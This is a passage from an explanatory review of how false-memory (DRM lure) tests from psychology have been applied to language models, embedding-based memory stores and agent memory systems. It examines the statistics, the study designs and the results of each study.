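Suppose a model accepts 0.30 of lures under the studied-only rule and 0.80 under the studied-or-related rule, and accepts 0.10 of controls under both. Because *b*₁ and *b*₂ are equal, the two equations differ only by *R*, so

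*R* = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50.

Putting this into the first equation gives

0.30 = 0.50 × [*S* + 0.10(1 − *S*)],

so 0.60 = 0.10 + 0.90*S*, and *S* is about 0.56.

The ordinary index for this model is only 20 points, but according to the equations, recollection rejection is hiding much of the effect of gist. If the exact detail disappeared and nothing else changed, *R* would fall to zero and the model would accept 60% of lures. This matters for a system that may later have to answer from a summary.

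The 0.56 combines vague familiarity with phantom recollection, and separating them requires the third, related-only rule. Under this rule, the system still accepts a lure that merely seems familiar but rejects one it "remembers" studying. With controls still at 0.10, the invented model would accept 80% of lures if the 0.56 were all vague familiarity, and 52% if it were all phantom recollection.

### Is guessing the same under every rule?

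The quick subtraction that gave *R* works only if the system guesses yes equally often under both rules, and people often don't. Nieznański, Ford and Obidziński (2023), in *Representation of shared surface information and false memory*, tested memory for pictures of doors. They estimated that people guessed yes 8–10% of the time when asked whether a picture had been presented, and 20–26% of the time when asked whether it had been presented or was similar to something presented. With abstract shapes, the figures were 23–27% and 42–45%.

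We have little reason to expect better of a language model that follows instructions closely. "Related" is a loose word, and a model can find some connection between almost any two things. It might count "chair" as related to a list about sleep because people doze off in chairs, which a strict rule would prevent.

The tester can measure the difference in guessing by including controls under both rules. Suppose the invented model had accepted 10% of controls under the strict rule but 40% under the loose one. Solving the same two equations with *b*₁ = 0.10 and *b*₂ = 0.40 gives *R* = 0.40 and *S* = 0.44. Assuming equal guessing under both rules would have overstated both *R* and *S*.

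Even with controls, the method assumes that people who have only the gist of an item attribute its familiarity to whatever source the rule names, and so say yes under every rule (Stahl and Klauer, 2008, *A Simplified Conjoint Recognition Paradigm*). A language model might instead lose the wording, recognise that "sleep" fits the theme, and accept it under the loose rule but reject it under the strict rule because the word "only" makes it cautious. The equations would count that as recollection rejection, although the model recollected nothing. One check is to repeat the test with a summary of the theme in place of the list. If *R* hardly falls, it was not measuring exact memory.

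An older dispute concerns equations of this type, which assume that memory either succeeds or fails, with guessing when it fails. Yonelinas and Jacoby (1996), in *Response Bias and the Process-Dissociation Procedure*, compared such equations with a signal-detection approach to an earlier two-rule method. One set of data did not favor either approach, but the all-or-nothing equations gave distorted estimates on other recognition data. So *R* and *S* should supplement the raw rates and d′ rather than replace them.

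Stahl and Klauer simplified the procedure by asking one question with three possible answers: studied, related or new. This cut the number of participants by two thirds, because the test needed one group instead of three. Liu and Brainerd reanalysed 176 conditions from 26 articles that used this version and concluded that it separates verbatim memory from gist. But the three-answer version seems to make recollection rejection harder, and many estimates were close to zero. The answer format can also change the findings. When Nieznański and colleagues gave each category of abstract shapes its own colour, phantom recollection increased in the three-answer version but not in the yes-or-no version, even after they matched the rest of the procedure.

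The original version is probably the better choice for language models. Its main drawback was the cost of recruiting three groups of people, but a tester can cheaply give the same model each rule in a separate conversation.

### A graded score from token probabilities

A yes-or-no answer hides how close the model came to giving the other one. Where the tester can read the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next tokens, each test item can have a graded score. Cao and colleagues use the log-odds:

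*a* = log [*P*(old) / *P*(new)].

The log-odds score is positive when the model favours "old" and negative when it favours "new". Suppose a model gives "old" a probability of 0.10 for a lure and 0.001 for a control, and gives "new" the rest. It answers "new" to both, so the lure-minus-control index is zero. But the natural log-odds are −2.2 for the lure and −6.9 for the control. The lure has a clear effect, and a longer list or a vaguer prompt might lead the model to answer "old" to it.

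Subtracting the average control score from the average lure score also removes any general bias toward saying yes, provided the bias shifts all the log-odds by the same amount. The tester should first add the probabilities of trivial variants such as "Yes" and "yes". The method suits models that answer immediately. If a model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning has usually determined the answer, so the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

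Many commercial services do not provide these probabilities. The tester can then ask the same question many times, in fresh conversations with random sampling, and use the share of "yes" answers as an estimate. This estimate is coarse. In the example, twenty attempts would produce about two errors on the lure, but it would take around a thousand attempts to produce one on the control. A confidence scale, like the four-point one Roediger and McDermott gave their students, requires fewer attempts, but a model's stated confidence is another answer and may not track its probabilities. If the service allows only deterministic output, in which the same prompt always produces the same reply, repetition adds nothing and the tester needs more lures instead.

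### How many lures are enough

Suppose a model rejects all 12 lures on a test. If its true error rate is *p* and the lures are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)¹². That chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches

1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22.

If a model rejects all 12 lures, its true acceptance rate could still be more than one in five, at one-sided 95% confidence.

| Lures tested, none accepted | True rate could be as high as |
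|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 55 | 5.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Chang and colleagues rated 55 word lists for gist, but even testing a model on all of them would not quite be enough to show that its error rate is below 5%. A tester who needs to detect rare errors will have to write new lists or use the log-odds.

Small tests are also unreliable for comparing models. If a model's true rates are 30% for lures and 5% for controls, an index based on 24 of each has a standard error of about 10 points, so the measured value could easily be anywhere between 5 and 45. With 100 of each, the standard error falls to about 5 points.

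Running the same 12 lists a hundred times does not help much. It produces 1,200 answers, and putting that number into the formula would suggest a true rate below 0.3%, but the answers concern only 12 lures. Repetition gives a more precise estimate of how the model treats those lures, but very little information about how it would treat others. The human norms show that lists differ greatly in how many errors they produce, so testers should average the repeated answers for each list first and then calculate the uncertainty across lists. They also should not count two lists with nearly the same theme, such as one for "sleep" and one for "bed", as independent.

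## Testing models on lists and facts placed in the prompt

The simplest way to run a lure test on a language model is to put the word lists in the prompt and ask about them. Three research groups ran the DRM procedure this way on models released before 2026 and found lure rates from zero to 32%.

### Three DRM tests

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison, in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. They put all the word lists in the first message of a conversation. Each later message asked about one word, and the model had to answer "Z" if the word was on a list and "M" if it was not. The unrelated control words came from DRM lists that they had not shown the model. Because small changes in a prompt can alter a model's answers, they repeated the test with 30 versions of the prompt, combining three sets of instructions with ten layouts. They did not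 let the models reason before answering.

They tested a small and a large version of each of three open models. The number in each name is its size in billions of parameters, or weights.

| Model | Studied words accepted | Lures accepted | Controls accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.8% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
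| Qwen2 7B | 98.3% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

De Langis and colleagues describe a test with 12 lists and 168 questions, but they print 18 lists with 18 lures, so anyone repeating the test should first work out which materials to use.

Gemma 2 9B shows the clearest lure effect, since it accepted a fifth of the lures and none of the controls. Its lure acceptance rate is far below the 84% that Roediger and McDermott found in their first experiment. The average doesn't show how the errors were spread. Gemma may have accepted three or four lures under nearly every prompt, or all of them occasionally, and a test builder would interpret those two patterns differently.

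Qwen2 7B accepted the most lures of any model, but it accepted controls just as often, so its lure-minus-control index is about −1 point. Its false acceptances therefore reflect response bias rather than gist. The model was not answering at random, since it accepted 98% of the studied words. Some of the prompts may have confused it. If it had accepted every word under ten of the 30 prompts and made no mistakes under the other 20, it would have accepted a third of the lures and a third of the controls. Results for each prompt would show whether this happened.

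Cao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a study list of 120 words, made up of eight DRM lists, and tested it either straight away or after arithmetic problems. It accepted every studied word in both cases. It also accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of the other unstudied words. Two smaller open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, also accepted every studied word but rejected every lure.

In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B the easiest version of the test. They showed it one list of 15 words at a time and asked whether a given word was in the list. They ran 24 published lists five times each, and the model never accepted a lure. The same lists produced a lure rate of 58% in an embedding-based memory. With only 24 lures, the model's true lure rate could still be as high as 12%.

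### Why the results differ

Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B are similar in size and come from successive generations of one family, yet one accepted 32% of lures and the other none. The test procedures differed in almost every way that could affect the results. Qwen2 was given all the lists at once and had to answer with arbitrary letters over a long conversation, while Qwen2.5 was given one short list and a plain yes-or-no question.

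Some of these differences look like less likely causes than others. De Langis and colleagues found no significant drop in accuracy on the DRM task as the conversation went on. The number of lists does not explain much by itself, because Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were given the same lists and accepted no controls. That leaves the answer format, the prompts and the model itself. Running both Qwen models through both procedures would separate their effects and take little compute.

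The choice of prompt can change which model of this size scores higher. De Langis and colleagues looked at cases where Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B differed by at least ten points on one of their five psychological tasks. When they switched to another prompt, the ranking reversed by at least as much 16% of the time, so a tester who used only one prompt could easily have ranked the two models wrongly.

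Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's errors as "highly consistent" with the human DRM effect. The model did accept more lures than other unstudied words, as people do, but the difference was much smaller. The *d*′ between lures and other unstudied words is about 0.4 for GPT-4.1 and about 3.0 in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment. With only eight lures, a rate of 11.4% is less than one lure per test, so a single awkward word could account for all of the model's higher acceptance of lures. The result is compatible with a small lure effect, but it does not show human-like false memory.

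The zeros for the two smaller models are equally weak evidence, because a model that accepts 6.8% of lures, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the other test, would reject all eight lures more than half the time.

None of the three tests provides much evidence on the gist account's second prediction, that lure errors rise as exact memory weakens. Every model accepted at least 98% of the studied words, so exact memory hardly varied.

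### A newer model and the problem of famous lists

Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, also never called a lure "studied" in any of the ten conditions in Zou (2026). *Can an LLM dream?* used the DRM procedure as part of a study of long-term memory in which the model had ten simulated days of conversation. The test came unannounced on the eleventh day, during ordinary conversation. The model answered once that evening, with the day's transcript in its context, and again after the night, with only its own written notes.

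In pilot runs, Zou found that the model could name the missing words of the classic DRM lists, presumably because its training data had covered them. Zou therefore built new lists from published word-association norms.

A model that recognises the sleep list may reject "sleep" because it has learned that this word is the lure, which would make its memory look better than it is. Anyone who tests a recent model with published lists, as all three earlier groups did, runs this risk. Zou's new lists also produced no lure errors, so familiarity with the old lists is probably not the main reason Opus 5.5 avoids these errors. But a model familiar with the procedure might still recognise the format of a new list.

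### Recombined facts are harder to reject

Another memory test from psychology is much harder for models. Participants learn a set of facts of the form "The *person* is in the *location*", and some people and places appear in several facts. The fan of a person or place is the number of facts it appears in. The test then mixes true facts with recombined foils, which pair a person and a place that were both studied but never together.

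Cao and colleagues first ran a small version on GPT-4.1 with 32 facts. Accuracy fell from 99.1% when every person and place appeared once to 91.5% when each appeared twice. Sensitivity (*d*′) fell from about 4.1 to 3.1, and people in an earlier experiment showed a similar drop, from 3.92 to 2.45.

Cao and colleagues then built a much larger version with objects in place of people. A program generated new identifiers for the objects and locations so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. The test had seven levels of fan, from 1 to 20, with 20 objects and 20 locations at each level. The model studied 980 pairs and then answered 1,960 questions in random order within one continuous prompt. Half the questions were about studied pairs and half were about recombined foils. They repeated this five times with new identifiers, for 9,800 questions in all, and counted an answer as "yes"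 when the log-odds of "old" against "new" were above zero.

| GPT-4.1's answers | Fan 1 | Fan 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs accepted | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| Recombined foils accepted | 16.9% | 52.5% |
| Average log-odds for studied pairs | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Average log-odds for recombined foils | −4.7 | About 0 |

As the fan grew, the model still recognized the studied pairs but became more likely to accept false pairs made from the same parts. Results were similar at fans of 1 and 2, and the increase started at 3. People err in the same direction. Cao and colleagues cite one experiment in which false alarms rose from 9% at fan 1 to 22% at fan 4, with no consistent fall in hits, and another in which false alarms rose and hits fell.

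A recombined foil is a stronger lure than a theme word because both of its parts are in the prompt. A model can reject "sleep" just by checking that the word is not in the list. To reject a recombined foil, it has to check that the object and location never appeared together, and a higher fan means more partial matches to rule out.

Two kinds of memory model make different predictions about this test. In ACT-R, a computer model of human memory, every additional fact weakens the link between a cue and any one fact:

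link strength = *S* − ln(fan),

where *S* is the greatest strength a link can have. Going from a fan of 1 to a fan of 20 takes about 3 off each link, so the studied pairs should become harder to recognise. GPT-4.1's evidence for them went up instead. Global-matching models fit better. They compare the question with everything studied at once and add up the similarities. A foil at fan 1 shares a part with two studied pairs, while one at fan 20 shares a part with 40, so its total rises even though no studied pair matches it exactly.

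This is familiarity without binding, in which the model has good evidence for each part but poor evidence about which parts belong together. It is not gist in fuzzy-trace theory's sense, because arbitrary identifiers have little meaning, and pairs of them share no theme that one false pair could fit better than another. A test of gist with pairs would need meaningful items, such as a nurse and a clinic that both appear in the study list but never together. These errors may still matter more in practice than errors with theme words, since crediting a real author with someone else's real book is the same kind of error.

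The order of the questions made a bigger difference than the fan. Between the first 280 questions and the last, false alarms rose from 12.7% to 64.9%, while hits rose slightly, from 95.5% to 99.0%. This seems partly due to a growing readiness to say yes, but *d*′ also fell from 2.83 to 1.92, so the model became worse at telling true pairs from false ones. Each question names another object and location and stays in the prompt, so the test itself adds distracting material. Because the fan levels were in random order, this drift cannot explain the differences between them.

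The design lacked unrelated controls, such as questions about an object that the study list never mentioned. The numbers for the highest fan are also puzzling. If each of 20 objects is paired with 20 locations, all 400 possible pairs are used and none is left to serve as a foil. At fan 12 there would be only 160 unused pairs for 240 foils. The increase that starts at fan 3 does not depend on these numbers, but the 52.5% figure is provisional until someone checks it against the stimuli that Cao and colleagues released.

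### When a later fact replaces an earlier one

A prompt can also contain several values for the same thing, only one of which is current. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) gave models a stream of values for 46 categories. For example, the value for "visual art" might start as "impressionism" and later change to "baroque". Each category had between 3 and 300 values, and the updates for different categories were mixed together. The researchers then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category.

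Psychologists use the term proactive interference when earlier material disrupts recall of newer material, and retroactive interference when newer material disrupts recall of older material. Models' average accuracy in recalling the latest value in a category fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300, while accuracy for the first value fell from 94% to 25%. All 39 models with complete results did worse overall on the latest value than on the first, whereas people in comparable experiments usually have more trouble with the older material.

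The errors, which come from a wider set of 54 models, show what kind of failure this is.

| Type of error | Asked for the latest value | Asked for the first value |
|---|---|---|
| Another value from the same category | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| No value given | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| Value from a different category | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Nearly right | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Value never shown | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The closest equivalent to a critical lure here would be a value that fits the category but never appeared in the stream, such as "cubism". Only about 20 of the 9,753 errors on the latest value were values that never appeared, whether or not they fitted the category. The models mostly gave a wrong value from the text or no value at all. More than 97% of the failures showed no sign of doubt, so many of the wrong values would count as confabulation in the broad sense, even though the models had not made them up.

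An earlier study, *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025), reached a different result on invented answers. It introduced this kind of test for language models and used up to 400 values per category. As the number of values grew, models first gave wrong answers from just before the correct value, then from further back. With the most values, they increasingly gave answers that had never appeared. The two studies may disagree because they used different models. Chattaraj and Raj also discarded any session in which they could extract answers for fewer than half the categories, which may have removed the sessions where models failed most completely.

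Adding values also lengthens the prompt, so Wang and Sun tested whether length caused the failures by keeping the stream the same length and changing how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect when asked about two categories but scored below 5% when asked about all 46, so length alone cannot explain the failures. But giving 46 answers is also harder than giving two, so the experiment does not prove that interference is the only cause.

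Models also confuse positions in much shorter sequences. In the n-back task, letters arrive one at a time, and the model has to say whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. When *N* is 2, a lure is a letter that instead matches the one immediately before it or the one three places back. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) reports results for 15 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. At *N* = 2, the median model wrongly called 79% of these lures matches, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. This is a very strong effect on the lure-minus-control index, but it has nothing to do with meaning. A high index therefore shows that lures attract errors, but identifying the cause requires looking at how the lures were designed.

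The newest proprietary models given the updated-values test include GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, both older than the current frontier. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest values, while GPT-5 scored 186 for first values but only 99 for latest values. Zou's 2026 test included a fan task, but Opus 5.5 got 96 to 100% of the questions right, too close to perfect to show whether fan matters. Finding out whether current models still accept recombined foils would take something like the 980-pair version.

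### Is this memory or just reading?

One objection to all these tests is that they measure copying. A model can answer "Was 'sleep' in the list?" by searching the prompt, so a correct answer doesn't show what the model would remember without the list in front of it. Barman and colleagues give a similar explanation for Qwen2.5-7B's perfect score.

One reply is that models still make errors when the text is in the prompt. In another experiment by Barman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B found facts in its prompt almost perfectly when there were fewer than 100 competing facts, and almost never when there were 200 or more. The fan and updated-values tests show the same pattern on a larger scale. Reading a long prompt is therefore harder for models than the objection implies. The errors in those tests, though, mostly involve real items in the wrong combination or position. They show that models can fail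 to select the right detail, but give little reason to think that models then fall back on gist.

A better way to test the objection is to remove the record that the model can look back at. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, using models that store a prompt in two forms. The attention layers keep a separate entry for every token in the KV cache, and the model can look back at any of them. The recurrent layers keep only a running summary of fixed size. The researchers let a model read a list of 8 to 10 related words, deleted one of the two stores, and then asked whether the exact word "sleep" was in the list.

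With both stores intact, the six models tested accepted at least 97% of the studied words and no lures. The next table gives the results with only the running summary left.

| Model, with the summary only | Studied words accepted | Lures accepted | Controls accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 98% | 87% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93% | 89% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48% | 29% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 72% | 45% | 0% |
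| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 99% | 18% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 100% | 72% | 0% |

The results for Qwen3.5-9B are very close to those of the Rice students, who accepted 86% of studied words, 84% of lures and 2% of controls. In separate tests with only the summary, the models almost never gave the value stored under a particular name or the item at a particular place in a list. This experiment can support a gist account because it removed the exact record, kept some of the meaning, and raised lure errors much more than errors on controls.

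It also partly supports the copying objection. The intact models seem to reject lures because they can look the words up, so their perfect scores are weak evidence of what they would do if they couldn't.

Deleting a store puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause some of the errors. For example, when Falcon-H1-7B kept only the KV cache, it accepted 60% of lures and 56% of controls, which looks like a general tendency to say yes. The researchers used 100 lists in each run, but published norms cover only a few dozen, so many of their lists probably shared a lure. Like other tests with standard DRM lists, the experiment also cannot separate gist from association.

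Afendulev and colleagues also tested recombined words. One list included "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the model was asked about "sunlight". With only the summary left, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such words, compared with 18% when only the first part had appeared in the list and 5% when only the second had. The effect is real but much weaker than for theme words, of which the model accepted 87%. GPT-4.1, with its whole prompt available, showed the opposite pattern, accepting few theme words and many recombined pairs. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but the contrast makes sense. A model that can look up individual words will rarely accept one that is missing, though it may lose track of which words go together. A model with only a summary may accept anything that fits the theme.

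Models that use only attention layers have no running summary of this kind, so the result does not directly apply to them. But a memory system can create a similar situation for any model by replacing a conversation with a summary before the model answers.

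## Testing memory stores that keep meaning and drop wording

Many chatbots and agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) search their stores of past conversations by meaning, so a question about "my daughter's school" can bring up a note about where someone's child studies. This kind of search could itself produce the sleep-list mistake, before any language model reads the result.

### How an embedding store recognises a word

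The store turns each entry into an embedding, which is a vector, and keeps the vectors. To check whether "sleep" is in the store, the system embeds "sleep" too and measures how closely its vector lines up with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way. If it is above a chosen threshold, the system treats the word as stored.

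Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested such a store on 24 published DRM lists. They set the threshold at 0.82, where the store accepted no unrelated words but did accept 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%). They compare this with a human rate of about 55%. Since nobody had designed the store to produce false memories, they conclude that such memories come from the geometry of meaning.

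They print the average similarities for four of the lists.

| List | Studied words | Lure | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 1.000 | 0.821 | 0.672 |
| Needle | 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.699 |
| Rough | 1.000 | 0.819 | 0.693 |
| Sweet | 1.000 | 0.835 | 0.700 |

The lures are much closer to the lists than unrelated words are, so the lure effect is real, but its size depends heavily on the threshold. "Sleep" passed by 0.001 and "rough" missed by 0.001. At a threshold of 0.84, the store would have rejected all four of these lures and still accepted every studied word, because a studied word matches its own record perfectly. The rule for choosing the threshold is also fragile, because it depends on the one unrelated word that comes closest to a list. Adding a control word even closer to a list could have raised the threshold and lowered the lure rate. Barman and colleagues say that the full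 curve of lure rates across thresholds is more informative than any single point.

This store kept a perfect record of each word, and its threshold was loose enough to accept near matches. A loose threshold is useful because users rarely repeat a stored sentence word for word, and a store that required near-identical wording would miss most of what they ask for. But the error has a different cause from the one in fuzzy-trace theory, where people accept lures because their exact memory has faded or fails to come to mind.

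### Is 58% a human rate?

The human figure of 55% is a recall rate from Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, but the store did a recognition task. On recognition tests, the Rice students accepted more than 80% of lures, while Chang and colleagues' students, who had not recalled the lists first, accepted 60%. The store's 58% is close to the 60%, but the test used few lists. With 14 of 24 lures accepted, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 39% to 76%. Barman and colleagues ran everything with five random seeds, but this does not narrow the interval, because a fixed embedding model gives a word the same vector every time.

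The store and the students accepted similar shares of lures, but the store was far better at telling lures from studied words because its hit rate was much higher. Chang and colleagues' students accepted 66% of studied words and could barely tell them from lures, with a *d*′ of about 0.16. The similarities of 1.000 imply that the store accepted every studied word, which gives it a *d*′ of about 2.8 with the 1/(2*N*) correction.

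In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman and colleagues changed the scoring to compare each test word with the centroid of the list, the average of its 15 word vectors, using a threshold of 0.864. The lure rate was again 58.3%. A centroid is close to a pure gist memory because it keeps the theme of the list and loses the separate words. Studied words no longer score 1 on this test, and an unusual one could easily score lower than the lure. The hit rate is therefore essential for interpreting the lure rate, but they show it only in a chart. A lure rate of 58% would closely resemble human results if the hit rate were 65%, but much less so if it were 100%.

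They also report a lure rate of 20.8%, or 5 of 24, for a graph memory, which links entries with similar embeddings and searches along the links. The graph itself may not have contributed to the lower rate. According to their description of the methods, they tested both systems by similarity to the centroid, with a different embedding model and threshold for each.

A third system searched by keywords and accepted no lures, because a lure such as "sleep" doesn't match stored words such as "bed" or "tired". Barman and colleagues argue that keyword search gives up too much to avoid lures, since it agreed with embedding search on only 15.5% of queries. That figure shows that keyword search is poor at finding entries by meaning, but it counts the embedding results as correct, so it doesn't measure how often either system found what a user needed. A system can also use embeddings to find candidates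 and then check their exact text.

### The lure theorem

*The Price of Meaning* also contains a theorem that seems to rule out fixing false recall by adjusting the threshold. It applies to systems that give an item with vector *x* the linear score *w* · *x*, where *w* is the query vector, and accept the item if the score reaches a threshold τ. The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose the lure's vector is nearly a weighted average of the studied items' vectors. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1, and the gap between the lure and the average has length at most δ.
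2. Suppose every studied item passes with a margin of at least *m*, so that each scores τ + *m* or more. Because the score is linear, the weighted average of the vectors gets the weighted average of the scores, which must also be at least τ + *m*.
3. The gap between the lure and the average can lower the lure's score by at most ‖*w*‖δ, which happens when the gap points directly against the query vector.
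4. The lure therefore scores at least τ + *m* − ‖*w*‖δ. If the query vector has length 1 or less, the lure passes whenever δ is smaller than *m*.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.80 and "bed", "rest" and "tired" score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86. The average of their vectors then scores 0.88. If the vector for "sleep" lies within 0.03 of that average and the query vector has length 1, "sleep" scores at least 0.85 and passes. If "sleep" were exactly the average, it would score 0.88, and any threshold high enough to reject it would also reject "tired".

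The printed proof depends on the limit on the length of *w* but doesn't state it. With a query vector of length 3, the same small gap could lower the score for "sleep" by 0.09 to 0.79, just below the threshold. Cosine similarity meets the condition because it scales every vector to length 1.

The theorem is correct with that condition added, but it does not explain the 58.3%. Barman and colleagues say that the gap δ was smaller than the margin *m* for all 24 lures. If that had been true at the threshold of 0.864, the store would have accepted all 24, but it rejected 10, so the premise must have failed for those 10. The researchers may have measured the margin at a lower threshold, but they do not give the values of δ or *m*.

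Another problem is that the theorem applies when every item is scored against one fixed query vector, but in an ordinary recognition test each word supplies its own query. "Tired" matches its own record and scores 1, while "sleep" has no record and scores 0.82 against the nearest stored word. Taking the best match is not a linear score, so the theorem does not apply, and a threshold of 0.9 separates the two words. A search for "words about bedtime" does use one query for all the items, but it can only return stored entries, and "sleep" is not one of them.

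The theorem fits best where a system has replaced its separate records with something like their average. Barman and colleagues accept that it does not cover systems that keep an exact record or check the answer in a separate step. They also predict that any retrieval system of the kind they define will accept related items about as often as true ones. Their first test contradicts this prediction, since the store accepted all the studied words and 58% of the lures. They declare a financial interest in Dynamis Labs, whose public repository holds the code for both papers. Anyone can use that code and the published lists to compute the missing hit rates and margins.

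### Agents that summarise their experience

An agent that keeps only summaries of its conversations can lose important details before it searches its memory. *MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" being shortened to "allergic to peanuts", which omits the most important detail, the severity of the allergy. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how a system can store a doubtful remark as fact, without its source, so that the agent later trusts it. The agent's answer would then count as confabulation in the broad sense, though the confidence came from the summary.

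The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that each round of compression drops rare details and advises developers to keep the raw records as well. If the gist account is right, keeping them should reduce lure errors in particular. Several studies from 2026 are relevant to this prediction, but none tested it cleanly.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that turn past tasks into written lessons and keep revising them. In their clearest example, they took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory and had it write lessons from them, one puzzle at a time, with the correct solutions provided. After repeated updates, it could solve only about 54% of the same puzzles. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results section shows that it is the accuracy.) When the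 model wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%, so the repeated rewriting seems to have caused the drop.

Another experiment gave GPT-5.4 the same batches of puzzles in the same order and varied only what it could do to its memory.

| What the agent did with each new batch | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
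| Added and deleted lessons but never rewrote them | 64.0% |
| Added lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

This is good evidence for keeping raw records, at least on these puzzles. The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one kind of written lesson and at most 70% with raw records.

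The results fit the gist account only loosely, because Zhang and colleagues measured how many tasks the agents completed and did not use lures. Some of the failures do look like gist errors. In a simulated household, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the agent when it also had to clean the object first. The lessons had kept the general procedure but not the conditions under which it applied. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model label the lessons stored during simulated science tasks. A memory built from all the tasks accumulated overgeneralised lessons at about five times the rate of one built from a single task, but it accumulated useless entries at about 20 times the rate. The gist account predicts that errors which fit the theme should increase most, so the larger rise in useless entries seems to reflect a general decline in the memory's quality.

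### A DRM task for robots

Rasheed and Kabtoul (*eMEM*, 2026) adapted the DRM procedure directly. They built a memory system for robots and a benchmark, eMEM-Bench, in which an agent tours simulated houses. For the DRM task, they chose four objects found in only one room of a house, added as a lure a similar object that was not in the room, and asked the agent about each. For example, the lure for a kitchen with a counter, sink, fridge and kettle might be "microwave". The system answered 86.7% of 60 questions correctly.

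That score is weak evidence of how well the system rejects lures. With four real objects for every lure, an agent that always says yes would score about 80%. Rasheed and Kabtoul do not say how many of the system's eight mistakes were lures it accepted and how many were real objects it missed, so it may have accepted most of the lures or none.

The same problem affects Rasheed and Kabtoul's comparison with simpler memories, which used 19 questions. The full system got 16 right and plain vector search got 11. The researchers attribute the gap to vector search having only similarity to help it reject lures. But if about a fifth of the questions were lures, accepting every one would account for only about four of vector search's eight errors, and the rest would be failures to find objects that were there. When they switched off keyword matching in the full system, it got 17 right, but a difference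 of one question is too small to interpret.

They also suggest that the system's summaries help suppress lures, the opposite of what one would expect from the gist account. They did not test the system without summaries, so the suggestion has no direct support. The system also did not have to rely on summaries at first, because it keeps the original descriptions alongside them until a later archiving step deletes the originals.

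Another of their tasks did include that step. They asked about real and absent objects after simulated delays of an hour to a year, with archiving along the way, and the false alarm rate stayed at around 15.5%. The lack of an increase after the original descriptions had gone doesn't necessarily count against the gist account, because the system keeps a separate list of the objects it has seen. That list survives archiving, so the exact detail needed to answer the questions was probably still there.

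### Lost sources and misapplied examples

*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) comes closer to showing what happens when a store discards its records. Ding and Wu gave six memory systems the same 56 conversations, in which facts changed or unreliable speakers contradicted them. The same language model then answered questions from what each system had kept. For every wrong answer about the source of a piece of information, they checked by hand whether the retrieved memory still contained that source.

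| Memory system | All questions correct | Source errors, source missing | Source errors, source present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 88.4% | 2 | 6 |
| Cognee | 81.7% | 1 | 9 |
| LangMem | 65.2% | 10 | 9 |
| Graphiti | 62.5% | 11 | 8 |
| MemoryOS | 60.3% | 13 | 9 |
| Mem0 | 41.5% | 20 | 7 |

The systems near the bottom of the table preserve less of the original conversation. Errors hardly vary when the source is present, so the model that answered the questions did not cause the differences. Losing exact detail clearly produced more errors of this kind. But forgetting a source is not a lure error. Somebody had stated the false values in these conversations, so the test had no equivalent of "sleep", a plausible item that never came up.

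Ding and Wu also show that storing full sessions does not ensure correct answers. When a model relied on a simple search over the unsummarised sessions, it answered only 68.3% of questions correctly, because the search often missed the relevant session. When they gave the same model the relevant sessions directly, it answered 93.3% correctly.

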